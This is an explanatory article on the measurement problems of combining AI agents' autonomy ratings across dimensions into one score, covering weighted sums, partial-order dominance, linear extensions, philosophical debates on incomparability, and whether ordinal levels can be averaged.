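# Combining several dimensions of AI agent autonomy into one number: the measurement problems

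## What is an autonomy rating, and how do several become one number?

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or steering a car. An autonomy rating places the agent on a scale of numbered levels according to how far it acts without a person directing it. Developers and policymakers want these ratings because an agent that acts alone needs different safeguards from one that waits for permission. Some ratings cover one aspect of the agent and give one level, while others cover several aspects, whose levels must either be listed separately or combined into one number.

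Researchers disagree about what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI focuses on the job the user hands over, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic focuses on who controls the steps and defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The broad definition above, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), requires only an AI model, an environment and actions.

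### Autonomy and capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the involvement of its user, who is whoever issued the request, whether a person or another AI agent. They distinguish autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs tasks and which developers usually measure by its success rate on benchmarks. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one has a lot if it runs unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can call only a calculator, but that processes calculations in the background all day with nobody watching, has low agency and high autonomy.

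Usage data partly support separating autonomy from capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measures how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it stops or somebody interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that capability alone did not drive the increase. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the user, which is in slight tension with the idea that it is the developer's design decision.

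Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As part of its evidence, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate is only loosely comparable to the Claude Code figure, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task and the Claude Code figure is the time the model runs.

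### One ladder of five levels

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. To show that the level can vary while everything else stays fixed, they take one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, and give it the same request each time, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

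At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search queries, summarising a report or completing a line of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, perhaps keeps some of the work, such as the data analysis, and can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who can no longer take over tasks in this way. The agent plans and executes over long stretches, and the user can comment, pause it and request changes but may have no way to edit its output directly. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent consults the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can monitor an activity log and intervene only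 with an emergency off-switch.

A level on this ladder does not measure the stakes. An agent whose user can only observe gets level 5 whether it runs in a sealed simulation or on a live trading account. Feng and colleagues therefore tie the level to its setting in their proposed "autonomy certificates", in which a third party would record the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

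Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" that a third party could use to find an agent's level. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and rates it level 5 if it reaches some threshold of success. If it fails, a standby user offers the kind of involvement typical of level 4, then of level 3, and so on until the agent passes. This procedure fits their definition badly, because the definition excludes capability while the procedure measures the least help the agent needs. A more capable agent will therefore tend to get a higher level, and so will any agent if the evaluator lowers the threshold.

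### Ratings on several dimensions

Other researchers rate several aspects of an agent's autonomy separately. Each aspect is a dimension, and an agent's profile is the list of its ratings, one for each dimension.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) derives a profile from an agent's source code, without running the agent. It applies this method to AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rates five dimensions grouped under impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions the system can take and the environment in which it runs. Oversight covers how its component agents are orchestrated, how humans are involved, and how much of its activity a user can see (observability). Each dimension has three levels, and a reader can find many of them in the code's settings. For example, AutoGen has a parameter for human input. If the developer sets it to "always",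 the agent seeks input after every step and gets the lowest autonomy rating on that dimension. Setting it to "never" gives the highest rating. An application that executes code directly on the user's machine also rates higher on environment than one that runs the code in a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.

Three researchers rated ten applications in this way. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement ranged from 0.67 for orchestration down to 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that the framework's settings do not reveal. That disagreement would carry over into any total of these ratings. The raters mostly agreed on the human-in-the-loop dimension, but even there Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent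 that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. They answer that it may depend on the kind of action awaiting approval.

Cihon and colleagues publish a grid that shows each application's level on each dimension, but they do not combine the levels into an overall score. Letta, one of the ten applications, is at the highest level on four dimensions and at the lowest on observability. The paper describes impact as the result of how actions and environment interact, but gives no formula for it. Impact ranges from that of a system without tools in a container to that of a system that can run code without restriction on the local machine.

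Anthropic also keeps its ratings separate. It used Claude to score a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, from 1 to 10 for autonomy. It then averaged each score within clusters of similar actions and plotted the clusters on two axes. Relocating reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while automated system health checks averaged 1.1 and 8.0. Adding the two scores would rank the health checks above the chemicals, 9.1 to 7.7.

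The profiles most useful for calculation are those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and drew out four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its levels adapt the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, from complete dependence on a person or other controller (0) to performing all tasks without oversight (5).
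- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the agent pursues fairly directly (1) to goals that it generates for itself without limit (5).
- Generality runs from mastery of one task (1) to the whole range of human cognitive tasks (5).

They then rated four systems: AlphaGo, the Go-playing program; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and Waymo's self-driving car.

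| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves unaided but people start and end the games, and a 1 for efficacy because it can affect nothing beyond a simulated board. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its answers affect the world only through the people who read them. Waymo's car gets a 4 for efficacy because it acts directly on physical traffic, and a 2 for generality because it only drives.

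These systems are dated, and their ratings serve here only as a worked example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 somewhat newer agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It puts chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3, browser agents at 4 to 5, and enterprise agents at 1 to 2 during design and 3 to 5 once deployed. These levels are based on documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections, without experimental testing.

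### From a profile to one number

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent with a profile and don't combine its dimensions into one score. They argue that each dimension raises a different question for whoever governs the agent, which is a reason to keep the dimensions separate. Autonomy bears on how closely to monitor the agent, efficacy on which safety requirements to impose, goal complexity on how to verify that it does what people intended, and generality on whether rules for a single sector will be enough. Two 2026 papers, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* and *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, do propose composite autonomy scores.

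A composite index is a single number calculated from a profile by a stated rule. Such indices are common in economics and public policy, and the standard manual for them is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD followed the manual's steps to build an index of fiscal advocacy. It started from an agreed concept, chose dimensions relevant to it, and took advice from an expert group on the weights. Building an index has three basic steps.

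The builder of an index first chooses its dimensions, which determines what the index measures. Autonomy is only one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, so a total across their table would measure agency in their sense, which includes all four and is wider than Feng and colleagues' sense. On autonomy alone, AlphaGo ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3 and beats ChatGPT-3.5, but it comes last when all four dimensions are combined.

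Next comes normalisation, which puts ratings with different units or ranges on a common range. A usual method is to subtract the lowest possible rating and divide by the distance from lowest to highest, so that every dimension runs from 0 to 1:

normalised rating = (rating − lowest level) ÷ (highest level − lowest level)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate every dimension from 0 to 5, so rescaling their ratings to run from 0 to 1 just divides them all by 5, and a builder could skip it. Rescaling matters more when the ratings come from different scales. An agent that does most of the work itself and turns to a person for direction could fit level 3 for autonomy on both Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and Feng and colleagues' scale. The first rating becomes 0.6, but the second becomes 0.5 because Feng and colleagues' scale runs from 1 to 5.

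Finally the builder weights the ratings and combines them. A weight is the coefficient that multiplies a dimension's rating, and the commonest rule is a weighted sum:

index = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × efficacy + w₃ × goal complexity + w₄ × generality

Adding up the ratings still means choosing weights, all of them equal to 1. AlphaGo then gets 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7, ChatGPT-3.5 gets 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and Waymo 14. Dividing by four turns the totals into averages (1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 3.5) and does not change the order. The sum treats every one-level difference as the same amount, although the levels are ordinal, meaning that their numbers give only an order. Waymo leads Claude by one point because it is one level higher on autonomy and one higher on efficacy, but one lower on generality.

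One of the four ratings, efficacy, already comes from a rule of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read it off a grid of three kinds of environment (simulated, mediated by humans, physical) and four degrees of impact (observation only, constrained, intermediate, comprehensive). Observation only scores 0 in every environment. If the environments are numbered 1 to 3, and the other three degrees of impact are also numbered 1 to 3, each remaining cell equals the sum of its two numbers minus 1. An agent with constrained impact in a physical environment scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as an agent with intermediate impact in a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and allow that the relative weighting of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses. Waymo's 4 for efficacy comes from this grid, so such an adjustment could change its total of 14 without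 any change in the car.

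## Can any two agents be ranked by how autonomous they are?

On a single scale of levels, any two agents are either tied or one ranks above the other. Agents rated on several dimensions are harder to compare, because one can be ahead on some dimensions and behind on others. Adding up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings with equal weights still gives a complete ranking, with Waymo first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo. Partial order theory, the mathematics of rankings that may be incomplete, separates the part of that ranking that comes from the ratings from the part that comes from the equal weights.

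### Dominance

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality, Claude's profile is (3, 3, 4, 3) and ChatGPT-3.5's is (2, 2, 3, 3). Claude dominates because it is higher on the first three dimensions and equal on generality. Two profiles are incomparable if each is higher than the other on some dimension. Waymo, at (4, 4, 4, 2), is two levels higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and efficacy and one level higher on goal complexity, but one level lower on generality, so the two are incomparable.

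The four systems form six pairs. Claude dominates AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. The other three pairs are incomparable:

- AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but is lower on everything else.
- ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than Waymo but lower on everything else.
- Claude is more general than Waymo, level with it on goal complexity, and lower on autonomy and efficacy.

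If one agent dominates another, every weighted sum with positive weights ranks it higher. Claude dominates AlphaGo on these ratings, so no choice of positive weights can put AlphaGo ahead. The total also ranks Waymo above both Claude and ChatGPT-3.5, and ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo, but these three results depend on the weights.

Fattore and De Capitani (2025), in *Partially Ordered Sets in Socio-Economic Data Analysis*, define a partial order as a relation with three properties, and "at least as high on every dimension" has all of them. Every profile is at least as high as itself. Two profiles that are each at least as high as the other are identical. If x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. A partial order can leave some pairs of profiles incomparable, while a total order requires every pair to be comparable. The numbers an index produces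 are always totally ordered, so an index cannot express incomparability. A set in which every pair is comparable, such as AlphaGo and Claude, is called a chain, and a set in which no pair is comparable, such as Claude and Waymo, is called an antichain.

Dropping a dimension can make an incomparable pair comparable, but adding one never can. In *An Analysis of the 'Failed States Index' by Partial Order Methodology*, Carlsen and Brüggemann use this to find out which indicators matter, leaving out one at a time and measuring how much the partial order changes. The index adds up twelve indicators for each of 177 countries, and they found that brain drain was one of the crucial ones. For the four AI systems, the crucial dimension is generality. Without it, Waymo dominates the other three, and only AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 remain incomparable. Leaving out autonomy removes one incomparable pair,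 and leaving out efficacy or goal complexity removes none. Excluding generality from an autonomy index therefore settles most of the ranking before any weights are chosen.

### Reading a Hasse diagram

A Hasse diagram is a drawing of a partial order. Each profile is a point, and a dominating profile is placed higher on the page than the one it dominates. A line joins the two unless a third profile lies between them in the order, because the path through the third already connects them. One profile therefore dominates another exactly when a path leads from it to the other, going down at every step.

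The diagram for the four systems has two rows, with Claude and Waymo on top and AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 below. Lines connect Claude to both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo to AlphaGo. No line connects Waymo to ChatGPT-3.5, so Waymo's higher position does not mean it ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy.

| System | Dominates | Loses by dominance to | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 | none | Waymo |
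| Waymo | AlphaGo | none | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | none | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlphaGo, Waymo |
| AlphaGo | none | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Waymo | ChatGPT-3.5 |

Claude and Waymo are both maximal, meaning that no other agent dominates them, but neither is a maximum, which would have to dominate all the others. The ratings alone therefore don't determine which of the four is the most autonomous.

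### Incomparable, equal or unknown

Claude and Waymo are incomparable even if every rating is exactly right. This is different from being about equally autonomous, and from having an unknown ranking, which better evidence can settle. For example, when Cihon and colleagues' three raters disagreed about what actions an application could take, a closer look at its tools might have resolved the disagreement.

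Philosophers have a test for whether two options are equal or incomparable. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two careers are not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

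We can try the test on agents using the equal-weight total. Suppose Claude's developer lets it work with less human input, and its autonomy rating rises from 3 to 4. Its profile is now (4, 3, 4, 3) and its total is 14, the same as Waymo's, so the two are equally autonomous on this index. If they are equal, any further improvement must put Claude ahead, and raising its goal complexity from 4 to 5 does bring its total to 15. But Waymo still drives a car through physical traffic and still has the higher efficacy rating. Someone who cannot say which agent is more autonomous either before or after this improvement did not think the two were equal.

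The test adds little where dominance is the only standard, because dominance never treats two different profiles as equal. It matters for the ordinary judgement that one agent is more autonomous than another overall. Incomparable agents can become comparable if their profiles change. If Claude's efficacy also rose to 4, its profile of (4, 4, 5, 3) would dominate Waymo's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools, so a finding that two agents are incomparable applies only to the agents as deployed.

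### Vagueness or a fourth relation

Several philosophers accept that Raz's careers are not equal but deny that they are unrankable. One reply is that the careers do have an order, but we know too little to see it. This is less persuasive for rated agents, because we have the ratings but lack a rule for trading one dimension against another.

A stronger reply is that "more autonomous than" may be vague, with borderline cases like those of "bald", which no count of hairs will settle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects on these grounds that the test cannot tell incomparability from indeterminacy, since a small improvement would also fail to settle a borderline case. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explain where the vagueness would come from. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on her heart, her muscles and joints, and other things, and there may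 be several admissible ways to combine them. Suppose Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse than Bill's, and imagine a long series of Suzys, each with a slightly stronger heart than the last. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no clear point at which the answer changes. D'Ambrosio and Hedden take no official stand on whether every pair has an order, but they are sympathetic to the view that every pair does and that it can be indeterminate which order it is.

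On this view, the three incomparable pairs differ. Equal weights put Waymo ahead of Claude by 14 to 13, while tripling the weight on generality puts Claude ahead by 19 to 18. If both weightings are reasonable readings of "more autonomous", the order of Claude and Waymo is indeterminate. But if the other three dimensions are weighted equally, ChatGPT-3.5 comes out ahead of Waymo only when generality has more than five times the weight of each. If no reasonable reading gives generality that much weight, Waymo is the more autonomous of the two, even though it does not dominate. Dominance is therefore a stricter test than ordinary comparison, and it sometimes leaves unranked a pair that almost everybody would rank.

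Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defend the strongest version of the opposing view in *The case for comparability*. They argue that any two things to which a comparative applies stand in some order: one is more F than the other, or they are equally F. They regard this as part of the logic of comparatives, like the rule that if John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, whatever the made-up word means. They exempt relations that people define by stipulation, such as the logicians' use of "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". Dominance between profiles is also a stipulated relation, so their argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply to the English phrase "more autonomous than", but it would establish only that an order exists, not how to find it.

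Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, draws the opposite lesson. She argues that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and she says a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

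Dominance often violates Chang's principle. Claude and Waymo are incomparable when Claude's generality is 3, but Waymo dominates if it is lowered to 2. An advocate of parity would conclude that dominance misses a real relation between the two. Elson (2014) rejects the principle in *Heaps and Chains*. He argues that "comparable with" is vague, so Chang's argument is most plausibly a version of the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap.

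John Broome tried to settle the dispute by arguing that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, so anyone who admits the first must give up the second. But critics have offered many counterexamples to the principle his argument rests on, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model that allows both. If the order of Claude and Waymo is merely vague, an autonomy score that puts Waymo ahead gives one of several permissible rankings, and it misleads only if somebody presents it as the only one. If they are on a par, every score is wrong about them, because one number must be greater than, less than or equal to another.

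### Averaging over the possible rankings

Somebody who needs a ranking, but does not want to choose weights, can average over every ranking that the ratings allow. A complete ranking that keeps all the dominance relations is a linear extension of the partial order. Four systems have 24 possible rankings, and only five of them keep Claude above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo above AlphaGo:

| Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
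|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude | Waymo |
| AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo | Claude |
| AlphaGo | Waymo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo | Claude | Waymo |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo | Waymo | Claude |

Counting from the bottom, Claude is third twice and fourth three times, so its average position is 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6. Waymo's is 3.2, ChatGPT-3.5's 1.8 and AlphaGo's 1.4. Claude therefore comes first by average position, whereas the equal-weight total puts Waymo first. Fattore and De Capitani also compare items in pairs, using the share of linear extensions in which one item is above the other, which they call the mutual ranking probability. Claude is above Waymo in three of the five rankings (0.6), and Waymo is above ChatGPT-3.5 in four (0.8). Treating these shares as probabilities assumes that the five rankings are equally likely, and the only basis for that is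 the decision to count each of them once.

Claude leads only because one ranking places Waymo below ChatGPT-3.5. If a panel judged that ranking absurd and removed it, Claude and Waymo would tie at 3.5 and the other two would tie at 1.5, even though Claude's and Waymo's own ratings had not changed.

An agent's average position also depends on which other agents are in the set. Without ChatGPT-3.5, only AlphaGo is left below Claude and Waymo, which tie at 2.5. If we replace ChatGPT-3.5 with an invented warehouse robot whose profile is (4, 3, 2, 1), Waymo dominates the robot but Claude does not. Three rankings are then possible, and the average position is 3.67 for Waymo and 3 for Claude. An agent can therefore gain or lose first place when another agent is added to the list. The weighted sum avoids this problem, because Waymo's total of 14 and Claude's of 13 stay the same whatever else is on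 the list. That is an advantage for a regulator who rates agents one at a time as they come to market.

Carlsen and Brüggemann argue that a weighted sum produces at best one of many linear extensions, and that some of them cannot be produced by any weights. The last row of the table is an example, with AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude above Waymo. A weighted sum ranks AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5 only if autonomy has more than twice the weight of generality, and Claude above Waymo only if generality has more weight than autonomy. No weights satisfy both conditions, though some other rule might produce the ranking. Whether this favours averaging depends on whether one finds that ranking reasonable. Averaging is not restricted to weighted sums, but a fifth of the average then comes from a ranking that no weights would justify.

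An average rank can also hide how uncertain an agent's position is. In a small worked example by Carlsen and Brüggemann, one object is incomparable with all the others because it has the highest value on one indicator and the lowest on the other. It occupies each of the four places twice in the eight linear extensions, so its average rank is 2.5, exactly the middle. An object that is always in the middle would have the same average. Fattore and De Capitani suggest publishing an incomparability score beside the ranking to show how far each position can be trusted.

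### What the methods promise and what they leave open

Fattore and De Capitani object to composite indices mainly because high ratings on some variables compensate for low ones on others and because the arithmetic does not suit ordinal data. Methods based on partial orders use only the order of the levels and never add them up. *Partial Order as Decision Support between Statistics and Multicriteria Decision Analyses* also objects that composite indices can hide conflicts between indicators. In its example, which uses UNICEF data on child well-being, Ireland ranks first under three different sets of weights despite doing strikingly badly on one of the three indicators. The index does not reveal this problem, whereas a table of incomparable pairs would prompt readers to check the indicators.

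Dominance ignores the size of differences, so a shortfall of one level counts the same as a shortfall of five. Waymo leads ChatGPT-3.5 on every other dimension but does not dominate it, because it is one level lower on generality. Uncertainty in the ratings can also change which agents are comparable. If another rater gave Waymo a 3 for generality, it would dominate both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude, leaving one incomparable pair instead of three. *Partial Order as Decision Support* acknowledges that the field has ways to handle noisy data but no established statistical test for a result such as "nothing dominates this object".

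The advocates also admit that turning a partial order into a ranking brings back part of what they object to. Fattore and De Capitani call the result "unavoidably forced", because it has to rank incomparable pairs. They describe a compromise, the bucket order, which puts items into ordered groups and leaves the members of each group unranked. For the four systems, the lower group would hold AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 and the upper group Claude and Waymo. This adds only one judgement to the ratings, that Waymo is above ChatGPT-3.5. Four of the five linear extensions also place Waymo higher.

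Thirty agents that were all incomparable with one another would have about 2.7 × 10³² linear extensions, so analysts take a random sample or use a smaller class of rankings, such as lexicographic ones, which Fattore and De Capitani recommend for their speed. In a lexicographic ranking, one dimension has absolute priority, and the next one only breaks ties. Four dimensions can be put in 24 orders of priority, and averaging over all of them puts Waymo first at 3.42 and Claude second at 3.33.

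| System | Equal-weight total | Average position, five linear extensions | Average position, 24 orders of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 7 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 3.6 | 3.33 |
| Waymo | 14 | 3.2 | 3.42 |

So a shortcut that looks purely computational changes which agent ranks first. Neither average uses explicit weights, but treating the four dimensions alike is itself a judgement about their importance. Maggino and Fattore acknowledge in *New tools for the construction of ranking and evaluation indicators* that their own method starts by assuming all dimensions are equally relevant. They would then add information to rank some of the incomparable pairs, instead of attaching numerical weights.

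More usefully, Maggino and Fattore propose that "evaluation need not imply aggregation". They compare each profile with chosen benchmarks instead of first ranking all the profiles against each other. In their example, a household's profile records which of five goods it lacks. Because people can be poor in different ways, they pick two incomparable profiles as benchmarks of serious deprivation. Any household whose profile equals or dominates either benchmark gets the full score of 1. Households between the benchmarks for poverty and for its absence get a fraction, calculated by averaging over linear extensions.

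The same approach would work for agents. A regulator could set the benchmark for strict oversight at (3, 3, 4, 2). Claude and Waymo both dominate it, so both would face strict oversight, and nobody would have to decide which is more autonomous. AlphaGo falls below the benchmark. ChatGPT-3.5 is lower on three dimensions but higher on generality, which makes it incomparable with the benchmark, so the regulator would still have to decide whether its breadth alone calls for the stricter rules.

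## Can autonomy levels be added or averaged?

A regulator comparing agents with a benchmark needs only the order of the levels. The totals that put Waymo ahead of Claude by 14 to 13 also require every one-level step to count the same. Whether we can assume this depends on the kind of scale the levels form.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale by how freely we can change the numbers without losing or distorting what they record. Such a change is called an admissible transformation. For example, we can convert a length from inches to centimetres, and *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that neither unit is more legitimate.

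| Scale | Example | Admissible transformation | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any new numbers, if different players still have different numbers | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any new numbers in the same order | Higher or lower |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | Sizes of differences |
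| Ratio | Length, duration | Multiply by a positive number | Ratios |

A statement about measurements is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. "20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. "The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 20 °C to 25 °C" is meaningful, because the rises are 18 and 9 degrees in Fahrenheit, which is still a ratio of two to one. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, "AlphaGo has more autonomy than Waymo" is false on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings and stays false under every renumbering that keeps the levels in order.

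Stevens concluded that we should use only statistics that remain valid when the numbers are transformed in ways the scale permits. His rule allows the mean for interval and ratio scales, but only statistics based on position, such as the median, for ordinal scales. Robinson (1965) traced much of the criticism of this rule to Stevens's own lack of clarity and restated it to say that a quantity qualifies if its value is the same for every legitimate way of assigning the numbers. A median of 4 does not qualify, because it becomes 6 if we renumber level 4 as level 6, but the comparison that one agent's median is higher than another's does.

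### Are autonomy levels ordinal?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their autonomy levels in words. At level 2, the system carries out a range of tasks while a person stays engaged and ready to take over. At level 3, it does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 4, it does everything itself in certain circumstances, and a person steps in outside them. Moving from level 2 to level 3 frees the person from constant attention, while moving from level 3 to level 4 gives the system the critical decisions in those circumstances. The definitions include no unit for comparing these two changes, so we can't call them equal increases in autonomy.

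SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, is even more cautious about the driving scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted. Its standard *J3016* (2021) describes the six levels as "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal" and "Never Fractional", so a driving feature cannot be level 2.5. SAE explains that the numbers do not imply an order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. One of the people behind the standard told the industry magazine *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021) that the scheme is a convention that "could be other than it is", and rejected labels such as "Level 2-Plus".

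However, the levels can be ordered by how much of the driving the system does. At level 1 it either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both. At level 3 it also watches the road, at level 4 it also deals with its own failures, and at level 5 it does all this wherever a typical human could drive. Each level includes the work of the one below, and SAE International mentions a "step-wise progression". The levels are therefore an ordinal scale of how much the system does, though they are only nominal categories when it comes to merit. They are not an interval scale of either, because the system takes on something different at each step.

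Even this order partly depends on ignoring where the car drives. SAE International treats the system's role and its operating conditions as separate axes but merges them into one set of levels for simplicity. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be level 4, while a feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather may be only level 3, although it is technically much more demanding. If we rated role and conditions separately, the shuttle would rank higher on role and lower on conditions, so neither system would rank above the other overall. A single autonomy scale can therefore already be a composite index before anyone combines it with another dimension.

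SAE International also assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent and states that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level, so testing cars could not provide evidence that the levels are equally spaced.

### The relabelling test

If the levels are ordinal, we can renumber them from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 without changing their order or the description of any agent. Waymo's profile of (4, 4, 4, 2) becomes (6, 6, 6, 2), and Claude's (3, 3, 4, 3) becomes (5, 5, 6, 5).

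| System | Total with levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Total with levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 7 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 21 |
| Waymo | 14 | 20 |

Waymo's total goes from one point above Claude's to one point below it. The statement that Waymo's total is higher is therefore not meaningful for these ratings. Averaging the four ratings does not help, and neither does multiplying them, as some engineers do with risk ratings.

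Waymo is one level higher than Claude on both autonomy and efficacy (level 4 rather than 3), and Claude is one level higher on generality (level 3 rather than 2). Waymo's total is higher only if its two steps add up to more than Claude's one. With equal spacing, Waymo's steps add up to 2 and Claude's is 1, so Waymo leads. With the new numbers, Waymo's steps still add up to 2 but Claude's is 3, so Claude leads.

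The ratings are equally consistent with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and with equal spacing, so equal spacing is a hypothesis about autonomy that needs support. This is true even if nobody believes in the new numbers and equal spacing seems the natural default. A defender of the total would do better to publish it with the condition its ranking depends on. Someone who is confident that the step from driving tasks to several unrelated kinds of task is worth no more than twice the other steps can then accept Waymo's lead on that judgement.

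No common renumbering can reverse the order of the other two incomparable pairs by putting ChatGPT-3.5 above Waymo or AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5. But the four dimensions are different scales, so there is no obvious reason to renumber them all in the same way. If we renumber only generality, as 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, ChatGPT-3.5 scores 17 and Waymo scores 14. If we renumber only autonomy in this way, AlphaGo scores 14 and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 10. Only the three dominance relations hold under every choice of numbers, so summing unrelated ordinal ratings adds nothing reliable to the partial order.

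*The Autonomous Agency Scale* acknowledges that its averages assume equal gaps between adjacent levels. Anthropic made the same assumption when it averaged its risk and autonomy scores.

### The median and the minimum

Stevens's rule allows the median. Waymo's ratings are 2, 4, 4 and 4, with a median of 4, and Claude's are 3, 3, 3 and 4, with a median of 3. After the renumbering, the medians are 6 and 5, so Waymo is still ahead. The order of the minimums is also unchanged, since Claude's lowest rating is higher than Waymo's both before the renumbering (3 and 2) and after it (5 and 2).

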